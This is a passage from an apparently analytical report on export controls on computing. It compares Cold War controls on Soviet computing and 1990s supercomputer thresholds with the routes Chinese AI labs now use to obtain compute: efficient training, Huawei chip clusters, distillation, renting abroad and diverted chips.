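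Some substitutes are slow to develop even with a determined state's support. CNAS, which is generally sceptical of export controls, noted in 2020 that China had made limited progress after decades of trying to make its own semiconductors and turbofan jet engines. It recommended controls only where the target has no other viable way to get the technology.

### Workarounds that do not fit together

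The route count above rests on the assumption that every option works with every other, but real components often don't. *Measuring technological complexity* (Broekel, 2018) gives the example of an aeroplane. Engineers must fit the wing design directly to the way they process the aluminium, while electronic navigation is connected to the wings only through other systems. They can therefore replace the navigation without changing the wings, but they would probably have to redesign the wings to use a different metal.

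Chipmaking has many such direct links. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that the leading toolmakers complement one another, because a factory needs a complete production line that has been tested as a whole. Design software is hard to replace for a similar reason, since its libraries, the engineers' skills and the factory's specifications must all match one another.

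Suppose instead that any two options for different functions have only a one-in-three chance of working together. A route contains three such pairs, so it has a one-in-27 chance of working. Of the 27 routes left after three scattered bans, on average one would work, and it might be expensive. The regulator would have come close to a blockade without banning every option for any one function.

Whether Dallas or his critics are right about a given technology therefore depends largely on how modular it is. Standard interfaces let most pairs of options work together, so his argument is strongest for software and for systems assembled from finished chips, and weaker for chip manufacturing. How much growing complexity makes imitation harder in general is a separate question (see "Whether growing technological complexity protects the leader").

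### When delay is enough

Arthur's own work gives the defenders of controls some support. He and Wolfgang Polak wrote a computer simulation that began with a simple logic circuit and wired copies of it together at random. Whenever a combination met a need on a list, it became a building block for later ones. After about 250,000 steps, the program had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When Arthur and Polak removed the simpler needs from the list, the intermediate circuits never appeared and the complex needs went unmet. A country that cannot obtain or make an intermediate technology may likewise be unable to build what depends on it. But a country, unlike the simulation, can look at what others have built and work towards it deliberately.

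Weitzman's model also suggests how a control could slow a rival that has many routes open. If the rival is limited by its capacity to turn ideas into working products, the control forces its engineers to use some of that capacity to find and test a substitute for something they used to buy, while the leader's engineers work on the next generation. The effect is smaller if the control also draws new money and people into the rival's industry (see "Effects of controls on innovation in both countries").

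Dallas quotes a judgement that controls on commercial satellites for China were "at best a tool of delay". That is enough for a regulator who wanted only delay. If a rival needs three years to replace a component and the leader releases a better one every two years, the substitute is already a generation behind when it arrives. But once the substitute exists, the leader has lost the chokepoint, and probably the customer too.

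## Earlier cases: Soviet computing and supercomputer controls to 2016

The United States has tried to hold back a rival's computing before, and the results are known. The country and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet bloc from the 1950s. From the 1980s, it also set numerical limits on supercomputer exports, much as BIS now does on chips.

### CoCom and the decision to copy IBM

The United States and its allies coordinated export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they founded in 1949 and closed in 1994. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that no treaty bound its 17 members and that only the United States controlled re-exports. CoCom began to control computers in 1958. Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, describes how commercial rivalry among the members weakened the rules. In 1968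 American delegates argued that no computers should go to China, while Britain and Japan were looking for customers there. By March 1975 the members had dropped 41 of the 42 special restrictions on China, keeping only the one on computers.

Soviet engineers had built a good machine, the BESM-6, which came close to the Western state of the art. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2 (2017)* recounts that planners then gave up on outdoing the West and decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of mainframes introduced in 1964. IBM had designed it for mass production, and the planners hoped to have 35,000 copies, called Ryad, running across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. Engineers could copy a machine only after it existed, so this decision meant that Soviet computers would lag behind IBM's. During the Carter presidency, *Time* magazine described the Ryad machines as the most advanced in general Soviet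 use, and they were still close copies of the 1964 design.

The gap was as wide among the most powerful computers. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), identifies the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s as the most powerful computer the Soviet Union put into series production. Its ten processors together reached 94 million arithmetic operations a second. The American Cray-1 had reached 160 million in 1976.

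Researchers disagree about how much of this CoCom caused. Goodman and colleagues think there is a strong case that the controls worked, and say there were few successful covert purchases of Western high-performance machines. Their study had funding from the Commerce Department, which ran the controls. Galeev and Sastry also conclude that CoCom broadly worked, but they describe a great deal of smuggling, including the diversion of VAX computers in 1983. The two accounts are compatible if smugglers mostly got mid-range machines. In the best-known evasion, involving machine tools for quieter submarine propellers, Japanese officials registered the goods as older models that the CoCom lists did not cover.

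Other causes would have produced a lag even without controls. Galeev and Sastry report that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee could all be trying to buy the same IBM computer, often outbidding one another. Soviet shops had no charge accounts and did not computerise their stock control, so the Soviet industry had little of the everyday demand that funded IBM's next generation. Time put Soviet spending on the computer industry at $10 billion for 1970–75, with some 300,000 workers, so a lack of money was not the obvious problem.

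The controls were also never a complete ban. Aeroflot bought two American Univac machines in 1975, while the US government refused a licence for the much more powerful Cyber 76. Nobody can observe how Soviet computing would have developed if the country could have bought computers freely but still allocated them by ministry. CoCom probably mattered most for the few most powerful machines, which were hard to smuggle or copy.

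### A moving number for supercomputers

By the 1980s companies were making personal computers by the million, and in 1985 Washington stopped controlling exports of the simplest ones. It kept its controls on the most powerful machines. Japan was the only other important maker of these, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their exports. They first used a list of the ten or so fastest computers, then in 1991 replaced it with a performance threshold measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, MTOPS measured theoretical peak performance, adjusted for the length of the numbers a machine worked with.

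The limits below come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The first two defined a supercomputer. Computers above the other limits needed a licence for sale to countries such as China, Russia and India.

| Year announced | Limit, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
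| 1999 | 12,300 and 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose from 7,000, which took effect in January 1996, to 190,000, announced six years later, doubling about every 15 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a slightly longer doubling time of 1.43 years, or about 17 months, for the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's chips.

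The government mostly set each limit by looking at what companies were about to sell. In August 2000 it expected servers with eight ordinary processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available within months, so it set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit of 190,000 matched a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop was rated between 6,000 and 12,000. Many office workers therefore had a machine that would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

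An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and proposed an indexed one. The government in effect adopted an indexed limit, but tied it to mass-market products instead of the best machine. Such a limit doesn't guarantee any particular lead, because it rises whenever ordinary computers improve, whether or not the best ones do.

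### Between what is available and what the protected uses need

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart offered a method for choosing the threshold. They derived a lower and an upper bound from three premises that any such control depends on: some important military problems need very powerful computers, some hostile countries can make use of those computers, and governments can keep track of the machines.

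The lower bound for a control threshold is the performance a hostile country can get despite controls, either from the most powerful Western machine that nobody can effectively control or from the best machine it already has, whichever is more powerful. A threshold below that level burdens exporters without limiting what the country can get.

The upper bound on the threshold comes from the protected uses, each of which needs a minimum amount of computing power to be done usefully. If the threshold is above that minimum, a buyer can legally import a machine that is good enough. A control is therefore worth having only if its threshold falls between what is widely available and what the protected uses need.

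Goodman and colleagues judged whether a computer was uncontrollable by its size, price, age, the number of units sold, whether dealers handled the sales, and whether a customer could upgrade it without help. In 1994 a buyer could get a Silicon Graphics server with two processors for $128,000 and later add boards to reach as many as 18 processors, for a total of about $1.2 million. Thousands of these servers were in use, and the maker could not know how many processors each contained. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a model becomes uncontrollable about two years after its launch.

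For mid-1995 they put the lower bound at about 4,200 MTOPS. One group of military uses, including the development of acoustic sensors and some radar processing, began at around 7,000. Another, including detailed weather forecasts for military operations, began at 10,000. A threshold anywhere from 4,200 to 7,000 would thus have protected both groups. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,600 in 1997, which would leave the first group unprotected, and to pass 16,000 before 2000, which would leave most of the second unprotected too. The upper bound does not rise with the lower one, because better algorithms reduce the computing power a given task needs. New tasks that need more computing power can appear, but a government has to identify them.

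Many of the applications that the public thought the controls protected needed less computing power than the lower bound. Goodman and colleagues concluded that a country could do essentially all the basic computing for nuclear weapons design and code-breaking on machines that could not be effectively controlled. The computer used to design the F-22 fighter was rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half the 1996 limit even for military buyers.

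They recommended reviewing both the machines and their uses at least once a year. The government raised the limits often but gave much less attention to the uses. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the President's report justifying the August 2000 increase discussed 22 military applications, although a government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) also criticised the justification for the 190,000 limit.

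### Many small machines

Buyers could also join many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that clusters built from readily available parts had ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS. That was ten times the limit then in force for civilian buyers in China, and two and a half times the limit the government chose the following year. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". GAO concluded that the system of controlling individual machines was ineffective.

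Goodman and colleagues had been more cautious, and were probably right on the technical point. They noted that the networks joining ordinary workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside an integrated supercomputer. Clusters therefore did very well on work that divides into independent pieces, such as rendering images, but poorly on weather models and other problems whose parts must constantly exchange results. In most of the tests they reviewed, adding machines beyond about a dozen brought little gain. So a cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS could not replace a 70,000 MTOPS supercomputer for every purpose. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were also harder to run than to build, because without a vendor's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand.

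But a rival doesn't need uncontrollable computers to serve every purpose. Goodman and colleagues estimated that clusters or networks of these computers could handle about two thirds of the military research and development programmes they examined, at some level of adequacy. India's weather bureau received a Cray in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it, and Indian institutes responded by building their own parallel machines from commercial processors. The Param 8600 of 1992 combined 64 of these processors, and by 1995 more than 30 Param systems were running, some of them in Canada, Germany and Britain.

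In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser agreement that had succeeded CoCom, replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, the formula whose results AMD still publishes. It counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. The United States adopted it in 2006 with a limit of 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second, and had raised that limit more than tenfold by 2016. The new formula did not address clusters, which by then made up most of the world's fastest computers and had much better links than those of 1995.

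### Tianhe-2 and TaihuLight

The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha had been building supercomputers since 1978. In June 2013 its Tianhe-2 took first place on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers. It scored 33.9 petaflops, or 33.9 thousand trillion operations a second, on the list's test. The machine used 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel accelerators, and the university planned to upgrade it with newer Intel parts to a peak speed of about 100 petaflops.

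In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it would need a licence for these shipments, using the same kind of notice it later sent Nvidia about the H20. Intel applied and was refused. In February 2015 BIS put the university and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, saying that they had used Tianhe machines in "nuclear explosive activities". Intel's licence refusal became public that April. Other Chinese customers could still buy Xeons, which were ordinary server processors.

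In June 2016, fourteen months after the news, another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, took first place. It used 40,960 processors designed in China and scored 93 petaflops, almost three times Tianhe-2's result. It stayed first until an American machine, Summit, overtook it in June 2018.

The Sunway programme began years before the refusal, although many people took the new supercomputer as proof that the refusal had backfired. An earlier generation of Sunway processors was running in a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway BlueLight, by 2011. Fourteen months would also have been too short to design a processor, manufacture 40,000 of them and build a supercomputer. The refusal may have brought the programme more money or attention.

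The refusal delayed Tianhe-2's upgrade by about three years, because the university had to develop its own accelerator to replace Intel's. The upgraded machine did not appear on the list until June 2018. Meanwhile, China as a whole moved ahead. Its best machine was now Chinese-made and faster than anything the United States had refused to sell it, so in the terms of Goodman and colleagues, the lower bound had jumped.

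TaihuLight was also less useful than its rank suggests. On a second benchmark, which depends more on memory and communication, it reached 0.37 petaflops, about 0.3 per cent of its theoretical peak, compared with 0.58 petaflops for Tianhe-2. TaihuLight's designers had given each processor great arithmetic power but slow memory, a weakness that ratings like MTOPS and TPP do not measure. Scientists who rewrote their programs for the machine did excellent work, and one team won the 2016 Gordon Bell Prize, the field's main award, for an atmospheric simulation. Few companies had reason to do the same, and Sunway processors never became a serious commercial rival to Intel's. China had shown that it could build a supercomputer for state use without American processors, but not that it could replace those processors in the market.

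### How far the analogy goes

Experience in the 1990s is good reason to distrust any threshold based on the peak speed of one device. Cluster builders combined workstations then, and Nvidia's customers can combine H20s in the same way. Huawei now links large numbers of weaker chips (see "Routes to frontier AI under the chip controls"). Communication between machines was the weak point of the old clusters, which supports BIS's decision to count link speed in 2022, though not the way it drafted the rule.

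Scale is the largest difference. In 64-bit arithmetic, TaihuLight matched roughly 1,900 to 3,700 H100s, depending on which of the H100's circuits one counts. xAI's cluster in Memphis has about 100,000 H100s. TaihuLight used 40,960 processors, and a government that wants one prestigious machine can order that many regardless of price. American exporters applied to ship 3.4 million chips to China in half a year, about 83 times as many. Replacing those chips requires factories that sustain commercial yields for years, and building supercomputers did not test whether China could do this.

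The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower, though a dominant supplier was not enough to make earlier computers controllable. In 1995 nearly all the important microprocessors were American designs, yet Goodman and colleagues still thought the machines built from them uncontrollable, because companies sold so many through so many dealers. AI chips differ because their production depends on TSMC, ASML and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, which a buyer cannot avoid by finding another dealer. Large AI systems also need special power and cooling, which makes them easier to find than a workstation. By the 1995 criteria, though, AI chips are still not fully controllable, since companies sell them in the millions and owners can resell them.

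In the 1990s workstation makers drove progress in processors, and supercomputer makers increasingly bought the same ones. AI data centres now pay for the most advanced chips, and these chips use memory and packaging that are not standard in office computers. If that continues, ordinary products should take longer to overtake a threshold than they did under MTOPS. The best gaming cards are an exception, as they have already passed 4,800 TPP.

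An upper bound is harder to set for AI. A weapons designer in 1995 needed a fixed amount of computing for a given task, but a laboratory trying to match the best American model needs more each year. A control can therefore still be useful even when last year's chips are widely available. The 1995 method applies directly to AI only where a regulator is worried about a fixed capability.

China is also a different target from the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry point out that it has recruited engineers from ASML and TSMC, sells its technology abroad, and is trying to stop its provinces from competing wastefully for the same resources. China can also retaliate, as its limits on rare earth exports have shown. The Soviet Union had no comparable leverage over the West's chip industry.

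## Routes to frontier AI under the chip controls

Chinese laboratories can make up for the chips they are barred from buying by training more efficiently, linking many weaker Chinese chips, learning from the outputs of stronger models, renting computers abroad, or buying diverted chips. Most leading laboratories seem to use more than one of these routes, so it is hard to say how much each contributes.

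### Training with less computing

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slowed links that Nvidia sold in China until October 2023. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that the run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The model performed about as well as the leading American models of the time, such as GPT-4o.

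Much of the saving came from a design called mixture-of-experts. In an ordinary language model, every token (a word or part of a word) passes through all the parameters. DeepSeek's engineers split much of the network into 256 small sub-networks per layer, called experts, and a router sends each token to only eight of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, so it does about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size. The real saving is smaller, because an ordinary model could match V3's quality with fewer parameters. The router can also overload a few experts and leave others idle. To balance the load, DeepSeek added a correction to each expert's score, which was lowered after a training step if the expert had received too many tokens and raised if it had received too few.

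DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which doubles an H800's speed and halves the memory the numbers take up. With fewer bits, rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the company first tried the method on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, and that no earlier large open model had used it in training.

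Mixture-of-experts makes slow links a bigger problem because data has to travel between experts on different chips. DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that each chip calculates on one batch of data while another batch is in transit. In the earlier example of a training step, an H800 needed 1.25 seconds and an H100 1.11. If the second of calculation and the exchange of 100 gigabytes overlap completely, both chips need one second and the slower link adds no time. DeepSeek reported an almost complete overlap. In this example, the method would stop working if the link were slower than 100 gigabytes a second, because the exchange would then take longer than the calculation.

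The $5.576 million covers only the final run. It excludes earlier research and trial runs, according to DeepSeek's report, and because it is based on rent, it also excludes the purchase of the chips. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the run's 2,048 chips would cost $51 million to $61 million. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts DeepSeek's cluster at 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation (30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s), of which the final run used 4 per cent. The trial runs are a large part of the real cost because the engineers used them to find out which savings worked.

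DeepSeek's next generation of models apparently used better chips as well as efficient methods. The research group Unemployment Labs looked for traces of the hardware in the published parameters of Chinese models. Before training, software fills the parameters with pseudo-random numbers in a pattern that depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Training leaves some of these numbers almost unchanged, so the researchers could repeat the procedure for each type of chip and see which one reproduced them. Six models matched Nvidia's Blackwell generation: DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip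 NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, a Blackwell chip reproduced 461 of the 469 rows tested for V4-Flash, and an H100 could not.

The match identifies the chip that set up the parameters, but a developer could in principle have trained the model on a different machine. The match also does not show where the chips were, and Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells abroad. Unemployment Labs estimated that K3 and V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, but The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) notes that the group was not confident in its chip counts. The group valued some of the clusters at $200 million to $300 million, assuming $70,000 a chip. That would be 2,900 to 4,300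 chips, with 3.5 to 5 times the computing speed that DeepSeek used for V3.

### Many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones

Huawei's Ascend 910C is slower than Nvidia's H100, so Huawei links more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips in 16 racks with optical cables, at about 400 gigabytes a second per chip. Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in one rack, at 900 gigabytes a second per chip. At advertised speeds, the Huawei system is equivalent to about 295 H100s and the Nvidia rack to about 180.

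Mixture-of-experts models suit a system of this kind. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how DeepSeek runs V3 on H800s. To read a user's prompt, DeepSeek spreads the experts over 32 chips, nine to a chip. In a larger arrangement it places only two on each chip, which takes 144 chips, counting spare copies. A chip with fewer experts reads less from memory for each token but exchanges more data with other chips. A CloudMatrix has enough chips on one fast network to give each of a layer's 256 experts its own chip. Epoch AI adds that the messages between experts are very small (96 per cent are two bytes long, according to Huawei), so the slowness of each Huawei link matters less.

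This approach uses a lot of electricity. When the system came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that it drew roughly four times as much power as Nvidia's rack, or about 2.4 times as much for the same amount of computation. Chinese operators can tolerate the expense. If a CloudMatrix draws 420 kilowatts more than an NVL72 and electricity costs 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra bill is about $220,000 a year. By comparison, the system's 384 chips would cost $7.7 million at $20,000 each, the price Epoch assumes for one of Huawei's newer models.

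Memory is harder to get. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and estimated where the memory for them would come from:

- About 750,000 chips use a cheaper, slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make in volume. They read it at half the speed of the 910C.
- About 430,000 are 910Cs with high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled before the United States controlled it in December 2024, or that smugglers brought in during 2025.
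- About 240,000 have Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- About 80,000 have smuggled high-bandwidth memory.

The whole output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship. Epoch also expects the stockpile to run out this year. How quickly China can replace the stockpile depends on its chipmaking (see "Whether growing technological complexity protects the leader").

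Huawei planned to ship systems of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, but at that size it cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. Distant chips share parts of the network, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has asked why China can't put four or ten times as many chips together, given its cheap energy. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answers that China doesn't have that many. Chinese companies would have to concentrate their chips more than any American laboratory does, while competing fiercely with one another.

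Some Chinese models may have been trained on Chinese chips. Press reports described GLM-5, by the company Zhipu, as trained on Huawei hardware. But Unemployment Labs found that the newest Zhipu models in its sample had started out on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is reportedly delayed because the company lost access to Nvidia chips abroad. Meituan, a delivery company, says that it trained its LongCat-2.0 entirely on its own dedicated AI chips. If so, Chinese chips were enough to train at least one large model, but the company's statement is the only evidence. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, estimated that developers had trained over 90 per cent of Chinese language models up to 2024 on Western chips.

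DeepSeek is trying again with Huawei and is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### Learning from stronger models

In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a more capable one. These outputs are better examples than most text on the internet, and they include ways of solving problems that the stronger model's developers found only through costly training. A company that distils a rival's model therefore skips some of that training and pays mainly for the outputs. Developers often distil their own models, as DeepSeek did when it transferred the reasoning skills of its R1 series to V3. American companies object to rivals distilling their models on a large scale without permission. CNAS (2026) calls this adversarial distillation when it serves a foreign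 adversary, and says that Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several named Chinese organisations doing it.

Distillation doesn't move any controlled item across a border, so a chip rule cannot stop it. An American company can only block the accounts involved or hide what is worth copying. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Companies also hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful part for a competitor trying to catch up. Moonshot told Chinese media that the gains in K3 came from changes to the model's design, not from distillation.

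*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that a 16 to 1 American advantage in training compute would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. On this estimate, each doubling of compute adds about three and a quarter months to the lead, so distillation has the same effect as cutting the American advantage to 4 to 1. The estimate assumes that distillation accounts for the difference, but better training methods, or rented chips missing from the count, would also make Chinese models stronger than their estimated compute suggests.

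Distillation does not replace the other routes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, separates two stages of development. Pretraining builds a model's general ability from huge amounts of text and takes a great deal of compute, while post-training refines the model for particular tasks. Chan expects measures against distillation to slow the updates that laboratories release between their main models, because these updates depend on post-training. The main models need large pretraining runs, so a loss of rented compute would hurt them more. A laboratory also needs chips to run a distilled model for its customers.

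### Renting abroad

A Chinese company that rents a Blackwell chip in Malaysia or Japan never imports it, and this was generally legal before the November 2026 rule. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian report of a Financial Times investigation, gives figures for one deal. Datasection, a Japanese company that had recently moved from marketing software into data centres, agreed to pay $272 million for 5,000 Blackwells near Osaka to serve a $406 million contract with a large cloud provider, which the newspaper's sources identified as Tencent. If that contract runs for three years, as Tencent's reservation reportedly does, the rent is about $3.10 an hour per chip. A Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100s, so Tencent would pay roughly $1.24 an hour per H100 equivalent. In 2024 DeepSeek assumed $2 an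 hour for a chip slightly weaker than the H100. On these figures, renting was a cheap way to use the best hardware.

Nobody publishes how much capacity Chinese companies rent, and estimates vary widely. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria's April 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gave a plausible range of sizes for each known cluster, the largest being a ByteDance site in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. Its middle estimate was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an estimate from May, works down from total chip sales. Chipmakers sold about 20 million H100-equivalents from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and capacity reserved for the leading American laboratories leaves about 9 million for anyone to rent. That is the upper limit for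 Chinese customers, and the author thinks the true figure is probably near the bottom of a range that starts at 670,000.

By November ChinaTalk put the rented total at about 1.2 million (*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*). That was a fifth of all the compute available to Chinese companies, but a third of their compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the size ChinaTalk considers useful for training frontier models. Three sites in Johor held about 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

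Long-distance data delays would probably not stop Chinese laboratories from using chips rented abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk cited them in April as a reason for doubt. The chips in a training run exchange data with one another inside one data centre, and engineers hardly notice a fraction of a second's delay in their commands. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle.

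Chinese laboratories now depend on overseas compute to different degrees. Lin reports that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas compute. According to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the White House has said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and used data from American models. China's embassy called the accusations unfounded. ByteDance and Alibaba also wanted to run their own data centres in South-East Asia. They applied for licences for 1.12 million H200s there, nearly equal to all the capacity Chinese companies already rented, and BIS returned the applications without a decision.

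### Diverted chips

Smugglers usually sell chips to a company in a country where the chips are legal, and that company sends them on to China. In the largest American case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. The cloud company Megaspeed, based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the missing 50,000 are not necessarily all in China.

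Some of the hardware has certainly reached China. Jensen Huang once said that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle, and a full rack of 72 chips can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. But The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, whose title refers to a former Megaspeed executive, reports that Bloomberg found the serial number of such a rack in loan documents for a Shanghai data centre. Other records are harder to interpret. The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) describes a 2024 lease for 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989 petaflops. That is 0.97 petaflops a chip, close to the 16-bit speed of an H100. The H800 has the same speed and was legal to import until October 2023, so the lease doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chips.

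Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the total diverted to China in two ways. The first adds up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It discounts that figure for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up on the guess that only about a quarter of cases are detected, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year, which gives about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The two methods share some of the same reporting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

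Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China's customs record where a product was made, while exporting countries record where they sent it. If someone ships a Taiwanese server through Malaysia, China's figures count it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan's don't count it as an export to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping there. The category also includes ordinary servers, but units that came through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, a price that only AI servers reach. The paper finds at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If a typical server costs $400,000 and holds eight Blackwells, that would be 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents, in less than a year. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found a smaller gap for 2024 and 2025, when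 China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling has therefore probably grown, and Epoch's total for 2025 is out of date.

The largest single diversion happened through foundry orders rather than the smuggling of finished chips. After analysts found TSMC silicon in a Huawei processor in 2024, Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, estimated that Huawei had obtained about 3 million dies from TSMC through a Chinese intermediary. Assembled into Ascend chips, they would equal about 1 million H100s. ChinaTalk counted 600,000 single-die 910B chips and 650,000 two-die 910C chips acquired from Huawei by early 2026, which together contain 1.9 million dies. The TSMC dies would have been enough for all of them, though the Chinese foundry SMIC made some. A good part of the compute that analysts call domestic therefore exists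 because the controls failed to stop these foundry orders.

### How much each route supplies

ChinaTalk's April count gives an estimate and a range for each source of chips. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The last column gives newer figures, which differ in date and method. The table omits efficient training and distillation because they add no chips.

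| Source of compute | April 2026, millions of H100-equivalents (90% range) | Share | Newer figures, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 (0.40–0.57) | 16% | about 0.09 more from licensed sales in the autumn |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 (0.19–1.35) | 16% | 0.66 by the end of 2025 (Epoch AI) |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 0.90 (0.56–1.10) | 32% | 0.88 more from Huawei in 2026 (Epoch AI) |
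| Rented abroad | 1.03 (0.60–1.80) | 36% | 1.2 in November (ChinaTalk) |
| Total | 2.8 (1.8–4.8) | 100% | 4.6 in October (Institute for Progress) |

A second ChinaTalk author separately estimated how many chips China would need to train its models and serve its users, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The newer figures add up to about 4.2 million if Epoch's smuggling estimate replaces ChinaTalk's. That sum omits smuggling in 2026 and this year's output from Huawei's Chinese competitors, so it is consistent with the institute's total of 4.6 million, which ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports. ChinaTalk's November shares imply a higher total, about 6 million. A German article, *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), attributes a total of only 1.7 million to the same institute, with a 23 per cent share abroad. That would mean 0.4 million rented chips, less than half the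 institute's own figure of 1 million, so the 1.7 million probably measures something else.

The unit also affects the ranking. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents by calculating speed, which Nvidia had cut, but as nearly 1.8 million by how fast they read memory. For a company that mainly runs finished models for users, legal imports were therefore a far larger source than the table shows.

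### Whether efficiency cancels a deficit

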